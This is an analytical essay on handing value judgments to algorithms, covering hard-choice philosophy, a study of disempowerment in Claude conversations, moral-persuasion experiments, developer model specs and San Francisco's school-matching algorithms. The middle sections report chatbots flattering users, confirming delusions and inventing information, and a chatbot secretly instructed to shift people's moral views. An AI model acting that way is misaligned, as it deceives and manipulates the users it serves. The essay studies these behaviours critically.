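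Chang thinks people can withdraw a commitment at any time, but an algorithm adjusted to reflect one would keep applying it until someone changed it back. A committee that favoured premature babies in one budget might unintentionally favour them in the next five as well. The system would need to record which of its rankings came from a commitment, and ask people again from time to time.

It is also difficult to get a program to recognise a hard choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) examines two standard methods for pursuing several objectives at once. One weights the objectives and adds them up, which always yields a winner or a tie. The other, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that can't be improved in one respect without losing something in another. This can leave more than one option even when the choice is easy. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust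 and having a piece of cake. Both options remain because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

Wang suggests giving the program several sets of acceptable weights and letting it rank one option above another only if that option scores higher under every set. Suppose accountancy scores 8 for security and 5 for pleasure, and music scores 4 and 8. With weights of 0.6 for security and 0.4 for pleasure, accountancy wins by 6.8 to 5.6. With those weights reversed, music wins by 6.4 to 6.2. Because the winner depends on the weights, the program reports a hard choice. If a small pay rise lifts accountancy's security score to 8.1, the choice is still hard, because music still wins under the second set, by 6.4 to 6.24. A rise to 9 makes accountancy the winner under both. The program therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern using ordinary arithmetic.

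Wang hasn't tested this concept. Someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable. If the range is too narrow, the program will settle hard choices by itself, and if it is too wide, the program will refer easy ones to people. An engineer who sets the range from 0.4 to 0.6 has made an evaluative choice for every user, though a less intrusive one than fixing the weight at 0.5.

Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang told an Oxford audience in 2025 that designers also go wrong by relying on proxies, such as how closely an applicant's CV matches those of existing staff. Chang wants small, specialised systems that mostly process evaluative facts directly. Building them would be far more ambitious than adding a "too close to call" answer, which a hospital could do with its present software.

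### Goodman's hard limit

Chang requires a human in the loop because she thinks no machine can make a person's commitments. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had used her theory to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning requires an objective function that outputs a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Options on a par don't fit that pattern, so no objective function can fully represent the values of someone who faces hard choices. A program that maximises such a function can produce an answer, but it can't resolve the choice as a person would.

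Goodman uses this to criticize a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to start out uncertain about human values and learn them by watching what people choose. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, a program of this kind infers that she finds pie at least as good. But she may have found them on a par, or even had no preference until she chose. He cites psychological research in which people gave systematically different answers when asked to choose between things and when asked to price them, which suggests that people often construct their preferences on the spot.

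Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to be fair to men and women. He cites a survey that lists more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness. One requires that men and women have the same chance of a positive outcome, and another that the algorithm correctly identify good candidates at the same rate in both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three common conditions for fairness generally can't all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that leaving such a decision to AI would be "unconscionable".

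The proof shows only that an employer has to give something up. One definition could still be better than the others for a particular job. Goodman's general argument also applies most clearly to programs that produce a single score. Wang's design has several scores and no overall winner, so software might be able to represent a hard choice. The remaining claim for a hard limit is that software can't commit to an answer.

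Wang adds that Goodman, writing before ChatGPT, didn't consider large language models. An advanced chatbot can label a choice as hard and explain which option is better in which respect. Wang doesn't count this as facing a hard choice, since the model is predicting text and has no stake in the outcome. But this distinction hardly matters to a student who wants advice, so long as the chatbot identifies hard choices correctly. Wang doubts it could do so reliably, because data on what people chose rarely show whether they found the options on a par, didn't care or didn't know which was better.

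### Neither high stakes nor personal matters

Kozlovski does not think important decisions should be off limits to software, though many people would let it choose their toothpaste but not their spouse. His reason is that we already let AI trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars, and he thinks it can properly make some high-stakes decisions like these. He does not rule out personal decisions either. If there were a correct answer to which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd for them to ignore it just because the decision is personal. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

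For Kozlovski, whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure. When there is a best answer, we are like detectives looking for it, and a machine may be better at finding it. In a hard choice, where no option is best, we are authors who shape our own identity by choosing, and we give up that power if we hand the choice over.

He is right that the stakes don't determine whether a choice is hard, but they do affect how much it matters if a machine makes the choice without asking. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not in a case like that of Sartre's student. A sensible system would therefore return a choice to a person only if it is hard and also important enough to justify interrupting them.

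Some hard choices also have to be made quickly. A self-driving car might face many on one journey, and Wang points out that handing them all back to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and make it dangerous. In such cases people have to make their commitments in advance, when they set the car's rules. The use of force raises the same problem of human control, but more seriously.

### Perhaps one option is better after all

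Some philosophers think that hard choices, such as between two careers, are hard only because we don't know which option is better. Chang responds with a choice between two desserts. A person who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to her now, and she can still find that neither tastes better, even after someone adds whipped cream to one of them. Chang suggests that the same may be true of careers.

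That extension is the weakest part of her reply. A 17-year-old can't try out 20 years of legal practice in advance. Chang says we need only be certain enough for the decision at hand, but she accepts that this is harder when more is at stake. So ignorance is hardest to rule out in the choices where people most want help. A machine that stopped looking for facts too early would ask for a commitment when it should have kept looking.

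John Broome and others think that hard choices are cases of vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether music is the better career, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Step 1 of the small-improvement argument would then not be true, and parity would not follow. Chang gives two replies in the abstract of a 2021 chapter, which appears in her *Selected Publications*. The first is that stipulating that music is the better career leaves something still to settle, unlike stipulating how few hairs make a man bald. She also argues that in hard cases it is permissible to make a series of choices that leaves you worse off than you could have been, which would not be permissible if the cases were vague. Someone might give up the better-paid accountancy job for music, and later give up music for the ordinary accountancy job. She would then be $500 a year worse off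 than if she had kept the first job, but Chang thinks people need this freedom to change direction.

Neither reply is decisive. A stipulation about careers may feel unfinished simply because careers matter more than hair. A critic could also say that a theory is defective if it lets people end up in a worse job through their own choices. If Broome is right, Chang's objection to coin flips fails, because she allows people to settle vague cases arbitrarily. But somebody would still have to define "better use of the hospital's money" more precisely, and patients could reasonably object if the software supplier did so. The case for returning the choice would then rest on legitimacy rather than parity.

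### Prediction and permission

A machine that knew someone well might predict what she would commit to and spare her the trouble of committing. In Cheng's account, Chang accepts that machines can predict commitments, but replies that the machine's values and the person's will diverge unless the person actually commits. This reply is convincing for a first choice of career. If the commitment is what gives someone most reason to be a musician, predicting it doesn't give her that reason, just as predicting that a couple will marry doesn't make them married. The reply is less convincing once the person has committed. Her devotion to music is then a fact about her, and software that uses it to choose between two concerts is applying a commitment she has already made.

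People also ask others to choose for them. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. The parents' choice may not be a bad one, but a child who always follows their wishes becomes the person they want, and Chang thinks the child gives up some of her rational agency. This is a good argument against handing over every choice, but it doesn't show what is wrong with handing over one. Chang's own view that drifting is rational suggests that handing over a single choice can be reasonable.

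There may even be a positive case for delegating such choices. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when autonomous machines leave nobody responsible for an outcome. Someone who has to choose which of two relatives to care for might reasonably prefer not to be the one who decided. But she is entitled to seek that relief only when the choice is hers. If a hospital committee let an algorithm choose between premature babies and people with diabetes to ease its members' consciences, the patients who lost out would have nobody to ask for a reason.

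## What 1.5 million conversations show about people handing over value judgments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often people ask chatbots to tell them what is right. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The study looked at how often a conversation might "disempower" someone, meaning leave them with false beliefs, with value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acting against those values.

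The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might know what she thinks but, short of time, let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates her position.

### Three measures and a scale

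The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They compare this to the potential for harm in a doctor's power over patients. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their own health, so the potential exists even if the doctor never abuses that power.

The researchers rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three measures: distorted beliefs, delegated value judgments and delegated value-laden actions. For value judgments, "none" includes conversations in which Claude helps users work out their own values. If a user wants to study art, their parents insist on engineering, and the chatbot flatly replies that the parents are right, that one answer is enough for "moderate" because the stakes are high and the verdict is confident. A user who asks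 "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times counts as "severe". Someone who asks three anxious questions on the evening they discover a partner's affair counts as "none", since reassurance is appropriate in a crisis.

The scale also rates much ordinary agreement as "none". If a user criticises a colleague and Claude agrees, the judgment counts as the user's own. The rating is higher only if Claude adds its own moral verdict on the colleague.

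Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, first removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as routine coding, and those in which the user meant harm. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the total. Software grouped summaries of similar conversations so that the researchers could read about common patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

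To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the three measures and on four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus gave the same rating in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 per cent. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a program that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level out only when the right answer was "severe".

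A check this small can't establish how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. If it made that mistake in only about one in 150 of the conversations it received, that would account for every severe case of delegated value judgment in the study. Haiku's errors lower the count instead. In a separate test, Haiku removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

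### How often people handed over the judgment

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user routinely leaves moral questions to Claude |
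| Delegated value-laden actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, across several areas of life |

The averages are low partly because people use Claude for many things besides value judgments. Software development came up in about 40 per cent of conversations, and under 1 per cent of those were moderate or severe on any measure. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the moderate or severe share was about 8 per cent in the paper and closer to 9.5 per cent on Anthropic's chart. It was roughly 5 per cent for health and society.

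Comparing the cases with the number of people who wanted advice is more informative. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that about 6 per cent of conversations in March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance. About 0.5 per cent of the December conversations were moderate or severe cases of delegated value judgment. If all of those were requests for guidance, and the 6 per cent share also held in December, they would make up about one in 11 such requests. The true share is probably lower, because some of these users wanted verdicts on politicians or institutions.

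Users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "who is right?", and they rarely disagreed with the reply. Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and sometimes told the user to leave. Other users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives and sent them unchanged. A few regretted sending them, which the researchers' summaries describe with phrases like "it wasn't me".

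These details come from a model's descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and may label mere agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The descriptions are useful as examples of what can happen, but they may be harsher than most of the conversations in a group deserve.

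People delegate important work much more often than they delegate the judgment behind it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a Stanford team's study of roughly 250,000 conversations. In over half, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. But the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote.

### Approval and regret

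Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three measures of that potential. The reason could be that Claude flattered users, or that they wanted a straight answer and got a good one.

Users' apparent preference for disempowering answers matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit such answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The model's scores therefore didn't reflect users' apparent preference, but they didn't counteract it either.

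The researchers also looked for "actualised" cases, in which the user showed signs of adopting a false belief or regretting what they had done. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no actualised distortion of value judgment.

That zero is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The researchers had no confirmed example to test their classifier on, and it could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. It would therefore miss anyone who had absorbed another's values without noticing. The classifier did flag some cases among the conversations that users had rated, and these got fewer thumbs up than average, but one would expect low approval because the classifier looks for signs of regret.

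Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were handing over more value judgments or whether different people had started leaving ratings. Each transcript covers a single conversation, so it doesn't show whom else the user consulted or what they eventually did. Other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

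### Whose judgment is it?

Sharma and colleagues assume that a value judgment is authentic if it comes from the person's own deeper values, which people have to discover for themselves. A chatbot that substitutes its own judgment therefore risks disempowering the user, even if it is intended to help. The assumption is most convincing for what Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which people partly decide who to be. But if people settle what matters to them only by choosing, they may not yet have a value that a chatbot's advice could distort.

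It is less convincing elsewhere. People get many of their values from parents, friends and books, and they sometimes revise them for good reasons. If a man who sees nothing wrong with reading his girlfriend's messages changes his mind because a chatbot tells him it is a betrayal, it would be odd to call him disempowered. Sharma and colleagues could answer that he has discovered what his deeper respect for her already required, but that works only if he had such respect. They also left out users with malicious aims, reasoning that Claude should not empower them, so they evidently don't think acting on one's own values is all that matters.

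The researchers accept that deference is not a problem in itself. Children defer to parents, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority. A woman who knows that she blames herself for everything may be wise to trust a friend's judgment about whether she was at fault. Patients defer to doctors, but doctors have ethical training and patients can complain about them.

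Deferring to a chatbot is reasonable only if its judgement is good and it has enough information about the case. In personal disputes it usually has only one party's account. Anthropic's guidance study found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9 per cent of guidance conversations but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A user who defers to a sycophantic answer becomes more confident in the opinion they already held. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that such models made people less willing to repair real conflicts.

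This objection to deference depends on how good the advice is, so better models would weaken it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests on relationship guidance. But even a model that was never sycophantic would have only the user's account of the relationship.

### Experiments on moral advice

An experiment with a control group can show what users would have thought without the chatbot, which transcripts can't. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive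 chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5.

When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition changed little. The abstract says the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

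The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something again. Ratings in the control condition started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. An experiment in which the chatbot pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

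They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The evidence for this is weak, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still find it as convincing as a neutral chat.

In a Moscow experiment, giving reasons made an AI's answers more influential. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Some participants first heard other people on a video call, who were secretly working for the researchers, all give the same answer. Others first heard what they believed was an AI give an answer, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On most dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally said.

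The study's score, on which a lower number means more conformity, averaged 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The score is puzzling because Venerina and colleagues say they took its reference answers from the control group, yet the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's views. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, so nobody could question its reasoning.

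Changing your mind after hearing a reason isn't necessarily bad, and people who never did so would be poor moral thinkers. The worry is that whoever writes a system's instructions could move many people in one direction. Both experiments used systems designed to sway people, so they don't show how much ordinary advice shifts moral judgments.

Some evidence about chatbots without such instructions comes from politics. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, who gave several models no instructions except to discuss politics and include their own "subjective thoughts". The conversations made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

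### What developers tell chatbots to do

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By February 2025, OpenAI was encouraging thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as the model promoted no particular agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the later version's rules, including assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

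OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules users can change. Nobody can switch off the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Objectivity is a default that users can override only with an explicit request. Someone can ask for a one-sided case for vegetarianism, but the model shouldn't write one just because the user seems sympathetic. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without requiring an ethical justification.

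OpenAI argues that smarter models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If that is right, someone has to choose the trade-offs, and at present OpenAI's staff approve the final text after taking public comments. The document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says they don't yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do.

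Anthropic says that Claude should avoid overconfident verdicts based on one person's account. Its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, also says that guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. Honesty and preserving autonomy can conflict. Suppose a user stopped replying to someone after three dates and asks whether that was wrong. If Claude says yes, it was disrespectful, the answer should score well on Anthropic's sycophancy test, which rewards speaking frankly whatever the user wants to hear. But Sharma and colleagues use almost exactly this exchange as an example of mild delegated value judgment.

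A chatbot can also pass a test of whether it respects users' autonomy without changing its advice. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model grading replies to their invented prompts sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added words like "but you know best". The phrase does little for a user who will follow the advice anyway. Stating the value that the advice depends on would help more, for example that people owe each other an explanation even after three dates.

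### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thinks neither avoiding persuasion nor being objective is a workable definition of neutrality. Developers could train a chatbot to have no effect on how people vote, but it would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change someone's mind. Objectivity isn't enough because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true statements to include.

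He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Researchers would survey people on each side of a controversy and ask whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. This test is much easier to pass than one that asks whether they agree with the answer. Among the answers that every side approves of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. If 85 per cent of one side and 25 per cent of the other approve of answer A, while 55 per cent of each side approve of answer B, the chatbot should give answer B.

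Strict equality would require choosing B even if more people on both sides thought answer C was fair, say 64 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which would favour C. That version is better, because nobody gains from lowering approval on one side just to make the numbers match.

For some questions, even the best answer would satisfy few people. Stray had a small model write three answers to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide: one leaning towards no, one leaning towards yes and one listing arguments for both. He expects the third to be the fairest, but suggests that as few as 20 per cent of each side might approve of it. He hasn't run a survey to check. People use "genocide" both to describe and to condemn, so they may disagree about the deaths, the legal definition or the blame.

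Somebody also has to decide which groups count as sides, and Stray thinks a survey could cover perhaps three to five. He would usually leave out the case for a flat earth but include it for a user who believes the earth is flat, hoping that the better arguments win. Equal approval suits contested values better than contested facts. If half the public believed a false claim about a vaccine, an answer they thought fair might give the claim more credit than the evidence justifies. Stray replies that people who care about accuracy would reject an answer that left out important evidence, but they would have to know what that evidence is.

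His definition is meant for public controversies, and OpenAI could use it to check whether its objectivity default works. It is much less useful for the private questions that dominate Sharma and colleagues' worrying cases. A woman asking whether to leave her husband would gain little from an answer that equal numbers of married and divorced people would call fair. A chatbot could help her more by asking what she wants from the marriage and pointing out that it has only her account.

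## San Francisco's school assignment algorithm

A chatbot can help a family decide which school it wants, but if 40 families want the last 20 places at a school, somebody has to choose between them. Many American school districts do this with a matching algorithm, which takes every family's ranked list of schools and assigns all the children at once.

The program also uses the number of places at each school and the rules for which children have priority there. *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023) lists San Francisco's priorities. Younger siblings of current pupils came first, then certain children already in preschool at the school or nearby, then children from neighbourhoods with low test scores, then other children living in the school's area, and then everyone else. Parents call the whole system "the lottery", though a random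 number only broke ties between children with equal priority.

Before the program can run, the district has to decide whether having a sibling at the school should count for more than living in a neighbourhood with low test scores. Choosing how to combine the lists with the priorities also requires a value judgment, even though it looks purely technical.

### Deferred acceptance

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Student 1 ranks them B, A, C, while students 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. School A's priority order is 1, 3, 2, and B's is 2, 1, 3. C's order makes no difference.

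David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance algorithm in 1962. It first applies each student to the top school on their list. If a school has too many applicants, those with the highest priority hold its places for the time being, and the others move on to the next school on their lists. A student who applies later can take a place from someone with lower priority. The process stops when nobody has to move on.

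| Round | Applications | Holds A | Holds B | Holds C | Has to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B, 2 and 3 to A | 3 | 1 | | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to B | 3 | 2 | | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to A | 1 | 2 | | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to B | 1 | 2 | | 3 |
| 5 | 3 to C | 1 | 2 | 3 | Nobody |

Student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. No one with lower priority at a school took a place there from a student who preferred it to the school she got. Deferred acceptance always guarantees this, because a student who prefers another school to her own must have applied there and lost out to students with higher priority. Only students with even higher priority could have displaced them. Economists call such an assignment stable.

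Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, meaning that no family can do better by misstating its preferences. Under a simpler rule that made every place final as soon as a student took it, student 2 would lose A to student 3, find B already full and end up at C. Student 2 could have got B by falsely ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, trying for A first doesn't hurt student 2's chance of getting B, because B's place stays open to anyone with a better claim.

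### Top trading cycles

Students 1 and 2 each got their second choice, which is the other's first choice. The top trading cycles algorithm lets them swap. Each student points to their favourite school that still has places, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Since there are finitely many students and schools, following these arrows eventually leads to a loop. Every student in a loop gets the school they are pointing to and leaves, and the remaining students repeat the process.

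In the example, student 1 points to B, B points to student 2, student 2 points to A, and A points back to student 1. Students 1 and 2 therefore get their first choices, B and A, and student 3 gets C. No other assignment could give one student a better place without giving another a worse one. This is because students in the first loop get their favourite school, and anyone in a later loop gets their favourite among the places left, so they could do better only by taking a place from someone assigned earlier.

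Student 3 gets C under either method. But under top trading cycles, student 3 can complain that A went to student 2, who had lower priority there.

### Why no method can satisfy both demands

The example proves that no algorithm can both always respect priorities and never leave two students wishing they could swap. Student 1 has the highest priority at A and prefers A to C, so any assignment that respects priorities must give student 1 either A or B. Student 2 has the highest priority at B and prefers B to C, so student 2 must also get A or B. That leaves C for student 3. Because student 3 wants A and has priority over student 2 there, student 2 can't get A. Student 1 must therefore get A, and student 2 must get B. This is the assignment that deferred acceptance found, and it is the only one that respects every priority, but students 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping.

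Deferred acceptance gives each student the best place they could have in any assignment that respects every priority. The loss comes from the requirement to respect those priorities, rather than from poor design.

A district can't decide from the proof alone which demand to give up, because that depends on why the priorities exist. If student 3 ranks above student 2 at A only because of a random number, it seems perverse to deny two children their first choices to protect student 3's position. If student 3 has a brother at A, or comes from a neighbourhood the district has neglected for decades, student 3 has a much stronger complaint.

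Top trading cycles also lets students trade their priorities. Student 1 gets B by giving up a claim to A. When the economist Alvin Roth described a system of this kind in *San Francisco school choice goes in-house* (2010), a reader objected that families living near a popular school would have an advantage at other schools too, because they would have a valuable priority to trade. A district that gives neighbours priority so that children can walk to school may not want families to trade that priority for a place across town.

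### What San Francisco hoped for

San Francisco introduced its matching algorithm in 2011. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied why it disappointed almost everyone. From the policy documents of the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD), they drew out the values behind it and how it was supposed to serve each one:

| Value | How the system was supposed to serve it |
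|---|---|
| Transparency and predictability | A precise procedure that staff could explain |
| Equity and diversity | Any child could apply anywhere, with priority for those from neighbourhoods with low test scores |
| Good schools | Schools would improve because they had to compete for applicants |
| Community | Priority for siblings and neighbours |

A team of volunteer economists, including Roth, designed a system based on top trading cycles, and the school board unanimously approved it in March 2010. Most of the last-minute discussion was about priorities. In *New school choice system in San Francisco* (2010), Roth expected the board to adjust these from year to year. He thought the good thing about the design was that parents could safely list their true preferences whatever priorities the board chose.

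That September the district decided to write the software itself because it was worried about sharing confidential data. Staff promised to publish documentation by February 2011. In June, Roth (2011) still couldn't find a description of the algorithm in anything the district had released.

In December 2018 the board voted to design a replacement. It had found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, although the policy's first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation. Many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. This doesn't prove that the algorithm was responsible. San Francisco Public Press also mentions income inequality, changing demographics, housing costs and the growth of language programmes as possible factors, though the researchers and local education leaders it consulted mostly blamed school choice.

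Some of the system's problems came from mistaken beliefs about families, some from disagreement over who should get priority, and others from goals that no method of assigning places could achieve.

### Mistakes about families

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, read 12 discussions on Reddit and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The system relied on families knowing how they would rank the city's 72 elementary schools. One parent said visiting them was like a full-time job. The system also relied on families accepting their results once they understood the procedure, but none of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it, and one said it "could be bingo in the background".

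The interviewees were mostly well off, and every household that answered a question about education included someone with a degree. They don't represent the poorer families the system was meant to help. But if these parents couldn't understand the algorithm, parents with less time or little English probably found it no easier.

The share of children who get their first choice is a poor measure of access to good schools. Among children with priority because of their neighbourhood's test scores, 96 per cent got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children. But they enrolled in schools where, on average, 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57 per cent for other children. The priority probably did help, since the average in their own neighbourhoods' schools was only 32 per cent. But a family without a car may list a mediocre school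 first because it is the only one they can reach, and getting a place there still raises the first-choice rate.

Participation is unequal in Los Angeles, as in San Francisco. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Who Chooses and Who Benefits*, Los Angeles students who apply to choice programmes are about two and a half grade levels ahead of those who don't. When new programmes opened, applications from the surrounding neighbourhoods rose by roughly 20 per cent, but the same sorts of families applied.

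Robertson and colleagues are less convincing about parents who tried to game the system. They suggest that better-off families may have been more strategic, because families without the neighbourhood priority listed 11.6 schools on average and those with it listed 5.5. But families with a 58 per cent chance of their first choice have good reason to list many schools, even if they rank them honestly. Robertson and colleagues themselves note that families with a 96 per cent chance may not have bothered to list more.

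They also describe the algorithm as strategy-proof and treat gaming as behaviour that its designers hadn't expected. But the software the district ran may have been at fault. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022) report in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* that the version used from 2010 to 2018 was a modified form of top trading cycles that was neither strategy-proof nor stable. Several of them work at Stanford and had advised the district. If they are right, parents who suspected that an honest list might hurt them were correct in principle, even if few could have worked out how to exploit the algorithm.

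The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on the Stanford team's recommendation. But Awadelkarim and colleagues describe it as in use from 2014, even though two of them also worked on the paper that gives the 2019 date. If researchers who worked with the district give different dates, parents could hardly have known which algorithm was assigning their children to schools.

A district can correct mistakes like these without changing its values. It can run buses, tell parents their chances at each school and have outsiders check the code. Robertson and colleagues also suggest asking families to weight considerations such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking dozens of schools. That would save parents some research, but many would have as much trouble choosing the weights as a student comparing two schools does.

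### Disagreement over who comes first

Better information about families would not have settled the argument over neighbourhood schools. Many parents near popular schools resented having no guarantee of a place there, and some attendance areas had more children than the local school could hold. But 54 per cent of kindergarten applicants for 2013–14 didn't list their local school. The school board once voted four to three against giving residents a stronger claim to their neighbourhood school, according to SFBay's *SF school board rejects high school assignment plan*.

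The priority for disadvantaged children was contentious for a different reason. The district assigned it by neighbourhood, so a prosperous family that moved into a gentrifying area could benefit while a poor family a few streets away might not. Allman and colleagues say that legal restrictions kept the district from using students' individual characteristics, so it had to use neighbourhood as a proxy.

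*Mechanism Design Approach to School Choice* (2021) warns that a priority rule that clearly favours minority students at a single school may hurt them when a whole district uses it with deferred acceptance. Suppose the district wants to help Ana and Ben, but not Carl. Ana ranks the schools X, Z, Y; Ben ranks them Y, X, Z; and Carl ranks them X, Y, Z. School X's priority order is Ben, Carl, Ana, and Y's is Carl, Ben, Ana. With one place at each school, Carl gets X, Ben gets Y and Ana gets Z.

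Now the district moves Ana above Carl at X. Ana takes Carl's place at X, Carl takes Ben's place at Y, and Ben takes Ana's place at X, which sends her back to Z. The reform has not helped Ana, and it has moved Ben from his first choice to his second. A board that had discussed only who deserved priority at X would not have foreseen this, which is a good reason to simulate a policy before adopting it.

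For San Francisco's redesign, the Stanford team used past applications to predict how families would rank schools under different policies, then ran the assignment 100 times with different lottery numbers. One policy divided the city into nine zones, limited families to schools in their own zone and reserved places at each school for children from different kinds of neighbourhood. Another kept citywide choice but gave children from disadvantaged areas much more priority.

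| | Actual results, 2018–19 | Zones with reserved places | Citywide choice with new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in schools with well above average poverty | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.29 miles | 1.91 miles |
| Children given one of their top three programmes | 80% | 59% | 74% |

The policies reduced segregation about equally on this measure, but zones gave families less choice, while the citywide policy increased the distance to school. Zones were also more predictable. For the average child, the lottery decided admission to 40 per cent of ordinary programmes under the citywide policy, compared with 9 per cent under zones. Allman and colleagues call choosing among such trade-offs a "value decision" for policymakers.

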